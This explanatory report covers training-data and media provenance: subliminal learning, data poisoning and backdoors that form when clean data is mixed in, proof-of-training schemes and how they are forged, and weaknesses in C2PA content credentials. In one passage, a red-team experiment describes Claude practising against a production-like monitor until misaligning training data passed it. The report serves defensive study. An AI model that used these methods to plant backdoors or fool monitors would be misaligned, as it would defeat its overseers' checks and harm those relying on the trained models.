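A provenance record for an article from the Pravda network could be accurate in every field. The source field would help a developer who had already decided to exclude the site. But the network can register new domains and other websites can repeat its claims, so someone has to keep judging which sources to rely on.

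### Traits hidden in ordinary data

A fact-checker could at least find the false claims in a Pravda article. In July 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect that leaves nothing for a reader to find, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a typical experiment:

1. Researchers instruct a language model, the "teacher", to be obsessed with cats.
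2. They ask it to continue lists of numbers. Its answers contain no mention of cats.
3. They fine-tune another model, the "student", on these lists.
4. They ask the student about its favorite animal. It sometimes favors cats too, and may even answer with a cat pun.

Cloud and colleagues found that the trait passed from teacher to student only when both started from the same trained weights. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarizes later work on how the trait passes between them. Schrodi and colleagues traced most of the effect to a few tokens at which teachers with different traits would have produced different outputs. When they left those tokens out of training, the effect mostly disappeared. Other researchers have transferred backdoors through subliminal learning.

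*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers evidence that the numbers have no hidden meaning that a reader could decode. Adding the same kind of random noise to the weights of the teacher and the student made the transfer of the trait 1.9 times as strong in one model, Gemma, and 1.3 times as strong in another, Llama. Noise should not have helped if the trait traveled through the meaning of the data. The signal appears to depend on fine details of the weights that the teacher and student share.

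Subliminal learning does not appear in every setup. Llama-3 models showed little of it with the usual training method, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026). The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. However, the first paper also produced the effect in Llama-3 by training only the matrix that converts tokens into numbers, so LoRA is probably not the whole explanation.

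Other researchers are trying to detect or block the transfer. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes one method that searches for a trait in a model's internal activity, averaged over a whole dataset. Another method is for developers who have several datasets for the same task, only a minority of which carry a trait. It generates text that reflects a consensus across the datasets, which keeps the trait out of the output, but it does not stop a model from learning the trait from any single dataset.

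A good provenance record could help where a content filter could not. If the record names the model that generated the data, a developer can avoid using that data to train a student with the same base model. This works only if the supplier named the right model, which nobody can confirm by reading the numbers. The record would also need to include the teacher's instructions, since the cat obsession in the experiment came from a prompt rather than the teacher's weights. If the teacher has a trait that even its owner doesn't know about, an honest supplier will still leave it out of the record.

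### Data written to pass inspection

Developers also screen training data with other AI models, which can read far more text than people can. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested such a screen against an AI system trying to defeat it. They told one of the company's Claude models to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned and would also pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production.

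Claude could practice against the monitor, and it succeeded after enough attempts. The data passed the screen, but training on it produced a misaligned model.

The researchers deliberately gave the attacker an advantage. A real attacker might not have access to the monitor, and Anthropic also uses other defenses. The researchers never deployed the resulting models, and they suggest using the examples they found to test and improve future monitors. The experiment doesn't show how often harmful data would pass a monitor that the attacker had never seen.

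As with signatures, passing a screen lowers the odds of harm only if harmful data passes less often than harmless data. Each practice attempt against the screen helps an attacker narrow that difference. A signed record that the data passed would be accurate, but its value would depend on whether the data's author had been able to practice beforehand.

### Clean data that strengthens the poison

A dataset can also cause harm after passing a harder test, in which someone trains a model on it and examines the result. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned data with little effect on its own could create a backdoor when diluted with clean data.

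In one experiment on subliminal learning, a teacher model told to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in response to prompts from a user called Michael. A student model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. A student trained on the mixture answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Longer training on the teacher's lists alone did not have this effect, and 20 times as many of them produced at most 4% German answers.

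They found the same pattern in three experiments without a teacher model:

| Behavior when the trigger was present | Poisoned data without the clean examples | With the clean examples |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting a 19th-century persona, after training on outdated bird names | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Giving misaligned answers, after training on examples of cheating | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Reading other digits as a 7, in an image classifier | 9.8% | 60.5% |

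In the cheating experiment, the poisoned examples came with an instruction asking the model to cheat. Developers use this technique to keep a model from cheating unless asked. When the training data also included clean examples under a normal instruction, misaligned answers became more common under the cheating instruction. Under the normal instruction, misaligned answers stayed about as rare as in the untrained model, so an ordinary test would have missed the problem.

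Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. The following version uses invented numbers. Suppose a model predicts a trait from two features, the task (writing number lists) and the trigger (the name Michael):

trait = 3*a* × task + *b* × trigger.

Each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The 3 means the task affects the data more than a single name does. Training adjusts the weights *a* and *b* to fit the data, favoring pairs with a smaller *a*² + *b*².

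In the poisoned data, both features are always present and the trait is 1, so any weights with 3*a* + *b* = 1 will fit. The smallest such weights are *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1. If Michael asks for a short story, the prediction is only 0.1, because the other 0.9 came from the number-list task, which is now absent.

Clean examples have the task without the trigger or the trait, so they require 3*a* = 0. The weights that fit all the examples are now *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. The model predicts 1 for any request from Michael, whatever the subject, and 0 for requests from other users. The poisoned examples are the same as before, but the clean ones have made the model's predictions depend on the name.

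The experiments used small models, with at most 8 billion weights. In the German experiment, the effect required a minimum number of poisoned examples and a trigger that was missing from the clean data. It was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones in task and format. Unrelated instruction data did not produce it.

These conditions could still arise when a developer buys similar data from two suppliers. An auditor might train a test model on each supplier's data and find nothing wrong. Both suppliers could sign accurate records, and the second might be honest. The backdoor would form only when the developer combined the two datasets. To find it, the auditor would have to test a model trained on the mixture, using prompts that happened to include the trigger.

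## Proofs that a model came from a stated training run

A developer's signatures on a dataset and a model can both be valid even if the developer trained the model on different data or copied it from somebody else. Showing that the model was trained on that dataset requires evidence about the training run itself.

Training is a long series of small steps. Let W₀ be the model's starting weights, which are usually random. In each step the training program takes a batch of examples, Bₜ, and adjusts the weights:

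Wₜ₊₁ = f(Wₜ, Bₜ).

Here f is the training code and its settings, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. After n steps the developer publishes Wₙ. A complete proof would show that training started from fresh weights W₀, that every step followed f, that every batch came from the listed dataset, and that Wₙ is the published model.

### Committing to the data first

The easiest measure is to publish a hash of the dataset before training starts. The developer cannot later substitute a more respectable dataset, but could still train on data other than the hashed dataset.

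Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tie the hash to the run. The developer hashes each example, joins the digests to a chosen random number r, and hashes the result:

seed = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ r).

This seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one letter of one example would produce a completely different order, so the developer cannot train on one dataset and later find another that fits the same run. The seed also blocks attacks that use specially made examples to push the weights in a chosen direction, because the attacker has to commit to the data before knowing which weights the examples will update.

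The developer's only extra work is computing one hash per example. The method does not work for reinforcement learning, where the data does not exist in advance. A verifier still has to check that the run followed the seed.

### Proof-of-Learning and its spoofs

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed checking a run by repeating parts of it. They wanted to settle disputes over stolen models by showing who had done the work of training:

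1. The developer saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights, every k steps. A log records the examples in each batch, their hashes and the training settings.
2. The developer encrypts the log for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp.
3. The verifier tests whether the starting weights look random. If the developer started from an existing model, that model needs its own proof.
4. For each pass through the data, the verifier finds the largest changes between checkpoints and repeats the training for those stretches.
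5. The verifier accepts the proof if each result is within a distance δ of the logged checkpoint.

The tolerance δ allows for tiny differences in how processors do the same calculation, which accumulate over a run. When Jia and colleagues repeated the whole training of ResNet-20, a small image classifier, with the same starting weights and batches, the result was almost as far from the original as an independently trained model would be. Repeating one step at a time kept the error to about 0.1% of that distance.

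Developers often save a checkpoint after each pass, so the proof may need no extra storage. A verifier who repeats five 12-step stretches of a 390-step pass redoes about 15% of the training. The largest model tested was ResNet-50, which was trained on 50,000 tiny images.

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, showed that a thief who has only the final weights can forge a proof almost for free. An earlier published attack had worked only with settings that the verifier should control. In the new one, the thief picks random starting weights W₀ and invents checkpoints along a straight line to the stolen model:

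Vⱼ = W₀ + (j/m)(Wₙ − W₀), for j = 0, 1, …, m.

The forged log gives a learning rate close to zero. When the verifier repeats the training from Vⱼ, the weights hardly move, so the result differs from Vⱼ₊₁ by about 1/m of the distance between W₀ and Wₙ. The thief makes m large enough to bring this difference below δ. The logged training data can be random. The forgery passed verification on both image classifiers that Jia and colleagues had used, even when the verifier checked every stretch. A smaller δ might also reject honest runs.

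A second attack exploits verifiers that check only the five largest updates in each pass. The thief carries out five large, genuine updates per pass and fills the rest of the log with invented checkpoints, so the verifier finds nothing wrong. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can prove a scheme of this kind secure without a better theory of how training behaves.

### Traces of the training data

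Proof-of-Learning is meant to stop people who want to avoid the cost of training. A developer hiding forbidden data may be willing to pay that cost, so Choi and colleagues set a stricter goal and add a test cheap enough to run on every stretch. It uses the fact that a model predicts examples it has just seen slightly better than new ones, then gradually forgets them. For an example d and a checkpoint W, they calculate

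M(d, W) = average loss on held-out examples − loss on d.

Loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. M should peak at the first checkpoint after the model trained on data d. Invented checkpoints lack this peak. If a log joins two separate runs, the checkpoints after the join show no memorization of the data before it.

The researchers trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on 8.8 billion tokens. They also examined published checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 1 billion weights. Testing 1% of the examples took about 1.3% as much compute as the original training, not counting any repeated stretches of training. The verifier needs access to the data, code and weights, which a company may not want to share.

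The test can reveal that a developer skipped listed data, but it cannot find extra data, because the verifier does not know which examples to test. Extra data may leave other traces, however. When Choi and colleagues mixed 5% undeclared computer code into one stretch of training, the weights changed by a suspicious amount, and repeating the stretch exposed the addition. A developer could hide the unusual weight change by leaving out some of the listed data. They acknowledge that their checks miss modest additions to a few stretches and therefore cannot rule out a backdoor.

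*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records every training step instead of saving occasional checkpoints. For each step, it logs a hash of the batch and short fingerprints of the weights before and after. It makes a fingerprint by combining the weights in fixed, randomly chosen proportions and hashing the results. The fingerprint after one step must match the fingerprint before the next, which makes it hard to insert an undeclared step between them. Random replays then check whether the recorded steps followed the declared code.

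The tests covered language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. At the largest size, training took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory. The program that signs the records runs on the developer's own machines, which is the weak point. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the developer cannot copy its behavior or modify it unnoticed.

### Secure hardware and signed lifecycle records

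A verifier can avoid repeating the training by relying on a chip manufacturer. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that isolates a program from the computer's owner and operating system. Attestation by such hardware works roughly as follows:

1. The hardware hashes the software as it starts.
2. The verifier sends a fresh random number, so that the owner cannot reuse an old report.
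3. The hardware signs a report containing the hash and the number, using a key that the verifier can trace to the manufacturer.
4. The verifier compares the hash with that of the approved software.

The hash covers the program but not the data it reads later, so the program has to record that data separately. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system from Intel that does this. The system hashes everything that enters or leaves each stage of a model's development, describes the operation, and signs the record with a key made inside the secure environment. Each record includes hashes of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can trace a model back to its data. A transparency log stores the records.

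Atlas added less than 8% to training time in tests on BERT, an older language model, and on search-ranking models built from language models with about 2 billion weights. It assumes the hardware works correctly and does not cover physical attacks or side channels, which leak information through signals such as timing. The prototype attested the main processor but not the GPUs, which do most of the computation in training large models.

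GPU support has improved since then. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that NVIDIA's H100 left its main memory and the direct links between GPUs unprotected. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) still described GPU attestation as better suited to checks on a single GPU than to frontier training. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (August 2026) describes newer chips that encrypt the links and let a verifier check the processor and GPUs together. This removes one obstacle to attesting frontier training, but such runs use hundreds or thousands of GPUs.

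For developers with older GPUs, *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes training on ordinary hardware and having a secure processor recalculate selected parts of the work. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) takes a similar approach to training that protects personal data. Both save computation, but they can miss a change outside the selected parts.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. *ZKBoost* (2026), which covers models made of decision trees, defines a zero-knowledge proof of training as one showing that the developer knows a dataset D for which M = Train(D), where M is the model. The developer first publishes commitments, short fingerprints that fix D and M without disclosing them. The verifier does not have to repeat the training or rely on a chip manufacturer.

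The developer builds the proof by rewriting the training calculation as equations between whole numbers and committing to the intermediate results. Random challenges then test whether the equations hold. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains sumcheck, a common technique that reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds. A sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds, and a false claim almost certainly fails one of them.

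These proofs are quick to verify but slow to produce. Kaizen, a 2024 system, takes about 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, an image classifier. *VeriLoRA* (2025) covers only LoRA fine-tuning. Xia and colleagues report proving times of 122 to 249 seconds per step for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving a fine-tuning run of 10,000 steps would take two to four weeks on one GPU. The proof would also take the original model as given, so it would not rule out a backdoor already in that model.

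*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) also ties the proof to rules about which data the developer may use. Swapping in an unapproved example, skipping an update or changing a setting should make the proof fail. Proving each step takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds on two to four GPUs. The guarantee allows for small rounding differences because the proof uses simplified arithmetic.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider it impractical to prove the full training of a large language model, so they prove the finished model's score on a test instead. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor chooses the test texts, and the developer proves the score. For a model with 13 billion weights, the main operations take 131 seconds to prove, however long the training lasted. The proof contains no information about the training data, and a backdoored model could pass with a valid proof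 if the auditor's texts did not include the trigger.

### Showing that nothing else was used

Proving that a developer used certain data is easier than proving that the developer used nothing else. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) gives an example in which a developer trains a model on a private collection first and on the approved data afterwards. The model did learn from the approved data, so a test for traces of that data would succeed.

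Unlisted data can influence a model at several points:

- Before the first step, through the starting weights. A seed computed from the data, or a proof for the earlier model, addresses this.
- During training, through extra steps or altered batches. Only a check of every step excludes this completely.
- After the last step, through further training. Comparing the published model with the final weights in the proof reveals it.
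- Through the listed data itself, if another model wrote it. The number lists that passed on a liking for cats would satisfy every check on the run.

Replaying a random sample of training steps is less likely to catch a developer who altered only a few. If a verifier replays 1% of the steps and notices any change in them, the chance of missing every altered step is about 8% (0.99²⁵⁰) when the developer altered 250 steps and 99% when the developer altered one.

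The 250 documents that created a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments contained about 420,000 tokens in total, few enough to fit in a single training step of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run, which used batches of 491,520 tokens. However, Souly and colleagues scattered their documents throughout training, and a backdoor planted in one early step might fade as training continued.

### Does data lineage reduce poisoning?

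Ahi, Agrawal and Valizadeh (2026), in *Introducing the LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI) for Trustworthy AI*, say signed records of training data are particularly important for mitigating poisoning and backdoors. They suggest logging dataset hashes before training so that nobody can rewrite the history. Their prototype signs the finished weights and logs a dataset identifier beside them, but it does not check that the training program used that dataset.

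The claim holds for some attacks and fails for others:

| Source of the harm | Signed records alone | Signed records and a check of every step |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changes the dataset after its hash enters the log | Exposed if the training program checks the hash | Exposed |
| The developer adds unlisted data | Missed | Exposed |
| An insider alters the training code | Missed | Exposed if the verifier requires particular code |
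| Someone edits the weights before the developer signs them | Missed | Exposed |
| The starting model has a backdoor | Certified | Certified, unless a check of its own training exposes the cause |
| The approved data already contains poison | Certified | Certified |
| Two datasets that seem harmless create a backdoor together | Certified | Certified |

In the last two rows, better cryptography would only make the record of a poisoned run more reliable. The threat model for the certificates in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) has the same limit, since it excludes a developer who can freely choose or forge the committed dataset.

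Once somebody discovers the poison, reliable records can still help investigators identify the models that trained on it, much as the attestations helped them trace the Ultralytics attack. A committed dataset also gives auditors something fixed to search. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a developer proves that a committed model came from committed data and later answers auditors' questions about both without revealing either. An auditor could ask, for instance, how many training examples contain a suspicious phrase, but would first have to know which phrase to look for.

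## Content credentials for images, audio and video

The origins of photographs, recordings and videos in training datasets are often unclear. The main scheme for recording those origins comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The scheme's records, called Content Credentials, are usually stored inside the media file.

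A credential can show which camera or program signed a file and reveal many later changes, but it cannot show that a scene was genuine or that a caption is true. Some cameras and checking tools have also failed to keep the record reliable.

### How a credential works

Suppose a news photographer takes a picture of a bridge with a C2PA camera, crops it on a computer and sends it to a newspaper.

1. The camera collects statements about the picture, which C2PA calls assertions. They might give the camera model, the time, the location and the action, "created".
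2. The camera hashes the picture file. It leaves out certain bytes, called the exclusion range, such as the space that will hold the record itself.
3. It puts the assertions and the hash in a manifest and signs the manifest with a private key. It attaches the certificate for that key and, optionally, a timestamp from an outside authority.
4. The editing program describes the crop in a new manifest, hashes the cropped file and signs with its own key.
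5. The newspaper runs a validator, a program that hashes the file again, compares the result with the manifest and checks the signature. It also checks whether the certificate leads back to an authority on a trust list, which serves as the trust anchor. C2PA (2025) has a separate trust list for timestamp authorities.
6. An app or website displays a summary to readers.

Google Messages has displayed content credentials on Android phones since September 2026. Users can find them by holding a finger on a photo, video or audio clip, tapping "Info" and looking for "How this was made".

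The hash in step 2 is a "hard binding", which breaks when a website recompresses the picture, even if the picture looks the same. C2PA therefore also allows "soft bindings", which identify a picture by a perceptual hash or by a watermark, a faint signal hidden in the pixels. As with the perceptual hashes of training images, an attacker can make a different picture match a soft binding, according to *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026).

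### What a valid credential means

According to C2PA's security guidance, hashes and signatures should make any tampering with the provenance detectable, but the design does not protect against someone removing the whole manifest. A picture without a credential may therefore have had one that was removed, although most pictures never had one.

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) identifies only two security claims in the specification: that a validator can detect changes to the credential, and that it can detect changes to the file outside the exclusion range. Neither claim is about the scene in front of the camera.

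Microsoft helped found C2PA. Its researchers Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) write in *Media Integrity and Authentication* that valid provenance does not prove that content is true, and that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer. Sood (2026) similarly warns phone users in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* that the app's feature shows a file's history, not whether the file is real or fake.

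Golaszewski and colleagues say that, in promotional material and public statements, C2PA's supporters have sometimes overstated what the technology delivers, and they worry that policymakers will rely on it too much.

Credentials can still help people defend real footage against claims that it is fake. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, recalls that the human rights group WITNESS began building tools for trustworthy capture about fifteen years ago, after people dismissed real footage from places such as Syria as false. A credential helps answer such accusations only if a forger could not easily have obtained the same one.

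### The Nikon Z6III

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released a software update that added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera. Nikon presented the service, then in beta, as a solution for media organizations and creators who need a high level of trustworthiness. About a week later, photographer Adam Horshack reported that he had made the camera sign a picture it had not taken.

PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) describes Horshack's test. The Z6III's multiple-exposure mode merges two pictures into one, and the photographer can choose a file already on the memory card as the first. Horshack had two Z6IIIs and turned on C2PA in only one. He used the other to photograph a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack!", then moved the memory card to the C2PA camera, selected this picture as the first exposure and took the second with the lens cap on.

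The black second frame added nothing visible, so the merged picture looked the same as the first one. The C2PA camera signed it, and the signature passed verification on the public website of the Content Authenticity Initiative, a group that promotes the C2PA standard.

The camera had read a file of unknown origin and then signed the result as its own, so Horshack had not broken any cryptography. Like TanStack's release job, the camera broke Biba's low-water mark rule. PetaPixel suggested that the mode should refuse unsigned files. Horshack suggested that the camera should not sign multiple exposures at all.

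Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service. Horshack meanwhile found a way to make a more convincing forgery. He converted an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airplane into Nikon's raw format, and the camera signed an exact digital copy of it.

The suspension stopped new users from installing certificates, but cameras that already had one could still sign pictures as long as their owners did not connect them to Nikon's cloud service, which would have deleted the certificate. Later in September Nikon emailed users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued, and that the credentials on existing pictures could no longer serve as proof of provenance. This included pictures taken by honest photographers. Timestamps could not be used to exempt older pictures, because the flaw had existed since the service began.

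Revoking the certificates had little effect on what the public saw. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains that the available validators did not check for revoked certificates by default. When Horshack forced the check, his forgeries failed validation. He asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source validator, to run the check by default.

Golaszewski and colleagues tested the pug picture again in 2026. Adobe's Inspect tool reported the signature as valid, and another validator, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Neither tool showed the revocation. The paper dates the revocation to November 2025 and the test to more than six months later, but the paper itself is dated 23 April 2026, less than six months after November 2025. Either way, the revocation was months old when the test took place. Nikon's service was still off in August 2026,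 according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026).

### Weaknesses in the standard

Golaszewski and colleagues argue that the fault in Nikon's case lies with the C2PA standard as well as with Nikon. Most of the team is from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one member is at the US National Security Agency. They describe their work as the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. They examined version 2.2 of the specification, several validators and version 0.1 of the program that certifies products. They also used formal methods, which means proving mathematically what each party in a protocol can and can't conclude from the messages it receives.

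To the two goals that C2PA claims, the team added three that it considers essential:

| Goal | Does C2PA claim it? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detect changes to the credential | Yes | Validators may accept a revoked key, so a thief can sign a false credential |
| Detect changes to the protected part of the file | Yes | The thief can alter the file and sign it again |
| Agree on the timestamp | No | Someone can replace it unnoticed |
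| Get the same result from every conforming validator | No | Validators contradict each other |
| Detect changes anywhere in the file | No | Bytes in the exclusion range have no protection |

The team concludes that C2PA fails on all five, but the first two failures require a stolen or misused key, as in the Nikon case, or a camera that will sign forged pictures. If someone without an accepted signing key changes a protected pixel, the hash will no longer match and a validator will detect the change.

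C2PA makes revocation checks optional to protect privacy. A validator that runs one must ask about a specific certificate, which can reveal to the certification authority what someone is viewing. The specification forbids downloading the authority's full revocation list instead, although Golaszewski and colleagues point out that doing so is more private.

The timestamp is added after the signature and covers it, but the signed data doesn't refer to the timestamp, so anyone can remove it and attach another. An honest timestamp authority gives only the current time, so a replacement from one can make a picture look newer but not older. This could still hurt a journalist who needs to show that a photograph existed before an event.

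Exclusion ranges can also allow undetected changes. Google's Pixel 10 Pro puts a photograph's location in the exclusion range, where a user can later remove it for privacy. The researchers changed the location in one such photograph, and Proofmode Verify, a conforming validator, displayed the false location without detecting the change.

Buchanan (2026), in *How to Hack Time, With C2PA*, showed in October that a dishonest signer can exploit exclusions. Buchanan published a signed photograph of a lottery ticket that had the winning numbers and a valid timestamp from hours before the draw, but the numbers had been edited in later. No verification tool Buchanan could find reported anything unusual.

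C2PA can't ban exclusions entirely. A PNG image, for example, contains checksums that a program has to correct after inserting the signature, so a signature that covered them would fail. Buchanan recommends that the specification list which parts of each file format a signer may exclude, and that validators reject any other exclusions.

Some credentials also stop working as they age. A picture from a pilot program run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, though nobody had changed the file. This is a problem for election records, which US law requires officials to keep for 22 months.

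Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification, from January 2026, and the Pixel 10 Pro both adopted some of the team's suggestions, but version 2.4, from April, addressed none of the remaining ones. According to Young and colleagues, the certification program also began to define security levels for signing certificates with version 2.3. These levels give validators better evidence about signers, so they can treat a well-protected device differently from a weak one. Golaszewski and colleagues had also complained that the program set no security requirements for validators and relied largely on what companies reported about their own products.

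A high security level does not guarantee accurate credentials either. Google's Pixel Camera app holds the program's highest rating, yet Buchanan (2026), in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, presented an AI-generated image that validated as an unedited photograph from the app.

Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA yet for financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence. The contradictory results alone support that advice, since a court could hardly rely on a signature whose validity depends on which website checks it.

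### Signed pictures of false scenes

Better engineering can address most of these faults. It cannot make a credential show that a scene was what it appeared to be.

Apple's Reference Image, a camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro, signs the pixel data at the sensor, which leaves much less room for tricks like Horshack's. Apple promises that users can verify "exactly what the camera sensor saw", but the simplest way to fake a photo with even a perfectly secure camera is to photograph a screen. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers immediately asked about this. They also pointed out that the photographer's anonymity depends on Apple's cloud, which develops the picture and signs the result.

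According to Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, its cameras can check that the subject was three-dimensional and not a flat image on a screen. As of December 2026, the service covers only still images.

Even a depth check verifies only the shape of the scene. Someone could park an empty truck on a bridge and publish the photograph as proof that the bridge held a 40-tonne load. The photograph would have data integrity, and its credential would correctly record the camera, time, location and depth data, but the claim about the load would be false.

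| Problem | Possible remedy |
|---|---|
| A validator accepts a revoked certificate | Require a revocation check |
| Someone replaces the timestamp | Bind the timestamp to the signed content |
| Someone changes an unprotected location | Cover the whole file, with extra signatures for permitted removals |
| A camera signs an imported picture | Refuse unsigned input, or leave the result unsigned |
| A camera photographs a screen | Check for depth, which makes the trick harder |
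| Someone stages a scene or writes a false caption | Investigate the event, because the credential has no information about it |

For the last row, a newspaper needs other photographs of the bridge, a witness or the truck's weighbridge ticket. Golaszewski and colleagues likewise suggest combining C2PA with fact-checking and reputation services.

### Credentials and watermarks that contradict each other

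Many AI companies also mark their output with invisible watermarks. Because a watermark is in the pixels, it usually survives when a platform strips the metadata. The industry presents watermarks and metadata as complementary, but software normally checks each one separately.

Nemecek and colleagues tested what happens when the two disagree. They generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL, an openly available model, and added a watermark with Pixel Seal, a tool from Meta. Then they signed two copies of each image with different manifests:

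| Manifest field | Honest copy | Misleading copy |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Created | Edited |
| Source type | AI-generated | Missing |
| Software | Stable Diffusion XL | "PhotoEditor/2.0" |

All 1,000 copies had a valid signature and an intact watermark. The Content Credentials Verify website showed an accurately labeled copy as AI-generated, but showed its misleadingly labeled counterpart as a human edit, with no mention of AI. The website warned that it didn't recognize the certificate's issuer, because the researchers had made their own certificate. A certificate from an authority on the trust list would have removed the warning.

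The paper attributes the deception to the omission of one field, which the C2PA specification permits. But the misleading manifest also contained a false statement, because it named an editing program that the researchers hadn't used. Nobody has to lie in the everyday version of the attack that Nemecek and colleagues describe. A person opens an AI image in a program such as Photoshop, makes a small change and exports it with a credential that correctly records the edit. The specification does not require the program to check for a watermark first.

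To catch such cases, the paper proposes a check that reads the watermark and the manifest together. The check counts the watermark as present if the detector correctly recovers at least 75% of its 256 bits. It then raises an alarm if a valid manifest doesn't disclose AI generation.

A picture without a watermark should match about half the bits by chance. If each bit is an independent coin toss, the number of matches has a mean of 128 and a standard deviation of

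√(256 × ½ × ½) = 8.

The threshold of 192 matches is therefore eight standard deviations above the mean, so that many matches would almost never occur by chance. In the experiment, unmarked images averaged 50.2% correct bits and watermarked ones 99.9%. The researchers also compressed or cropped watermarked images, or simulated screenshots of them, before signing them with the misleading manifest. The worst result was 90.2%, far above the threshold.

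The combined check classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including 2,000 with contradictory signals. The score was perfect mostly because the two groups were so far apart. The researchers controlled both the watermark and the detector, used one watermarking method and included no photographs from real cameras. A determined forger would also try to remove the watermark first. Other researchers have proved that generative AI can remove a broad class of invisible watermarks, and once the watermark is gone, nothing contradicts a misleading manifest.

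When provenance signals contradict each other, the contradiction doesn't show which one is wrong. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organization, found that Google's watermark detector classed five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google updated the detector after the investigation. A platform that treated the detector's result as final could have labeled apparently genuine photographs as fakes.

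Watermark checks are also limited. *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* (Novak, 2026) reports that Google's public checker, launched in October, recognizes only images made with tools from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. An image from any other generator can pass without a warning, so "no watermark found" means little unless the user already knows where the image came from.

### Microsoft's proposal to link the two

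Young and colleagues propose connecting the watermark to the credential, so that the two work as one system. An AI image generator would use it like this:

1. The generator creates and signs a manifest in a highly secure environment and stores a copy in a database.
2. It adds a watermark containing an identifier for that manifest.
3. A social media site recompresses the image and strips the manifest.
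4. A validator reads the identifier from the watermark, fetches the stored manifest and checks its signature.

Microsoft's report calls the result "high-confidence validation", meaning that under defined conditions a validator can verify claims about an image's origin and changes with certainty. The link would help with the contradictions that Nemecek and colleagues produced, because a validator could follow the identifier to the generator's original manifest and compare it with the newer one, which mentions only editing. This works only if the generator took part in the scheme and the watermark survived.

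Young and colleagues consider high confidence unattainable for a conventional offline camera and recommend signing inside secure enclaves, a kind of trusted execution environment. For devices with weaker protection, they want the certificate to record the lower security level and the display not to inspire too much confidence. The forged Pixel photograph is a reason to be cautious about devices with stronger protection too.

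The report also considers "reversal attacks", which make genuine content appear synthetic or synthetic content appear genuine. For instance, someone trying to discredit a real photograph of a politician might use an AI tool to alter a few background pixels. An app that shows only the label "AI-edited" would then cast doubt on the whole picture. Young and colleagues recommend that verification sites show where the edits are and, if possible, a small image of the original. A reader could then see that the politician's face had not changed.

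Public detectors also create the risk of an "oracle attack", in which an attacker who can query the detector freely alters an image, tests it and repeats until the detector gives the desired answer. Claude practiced against a data monitor in a similar way in Anthropic's experiment. Microsoft's researchers want companies to put safeguards in place, such as several watermarks or unique keys, before opening their detectors to the public.

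The report also suggests that public tools display only high-confidence results and leave weaker signals to forensic investigators. This would spare users some false alarms, but most honest photographs would have nothing to display, and the report acknowledges that people might dismiss legitimate pictures because they lack credentials. It also concludes that fingerprinting, which compares a picture's perceptual hash with those in a database, cannot provide high confidence, and recommends it for manual investigations instead.

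### Legal duties to mark AI content

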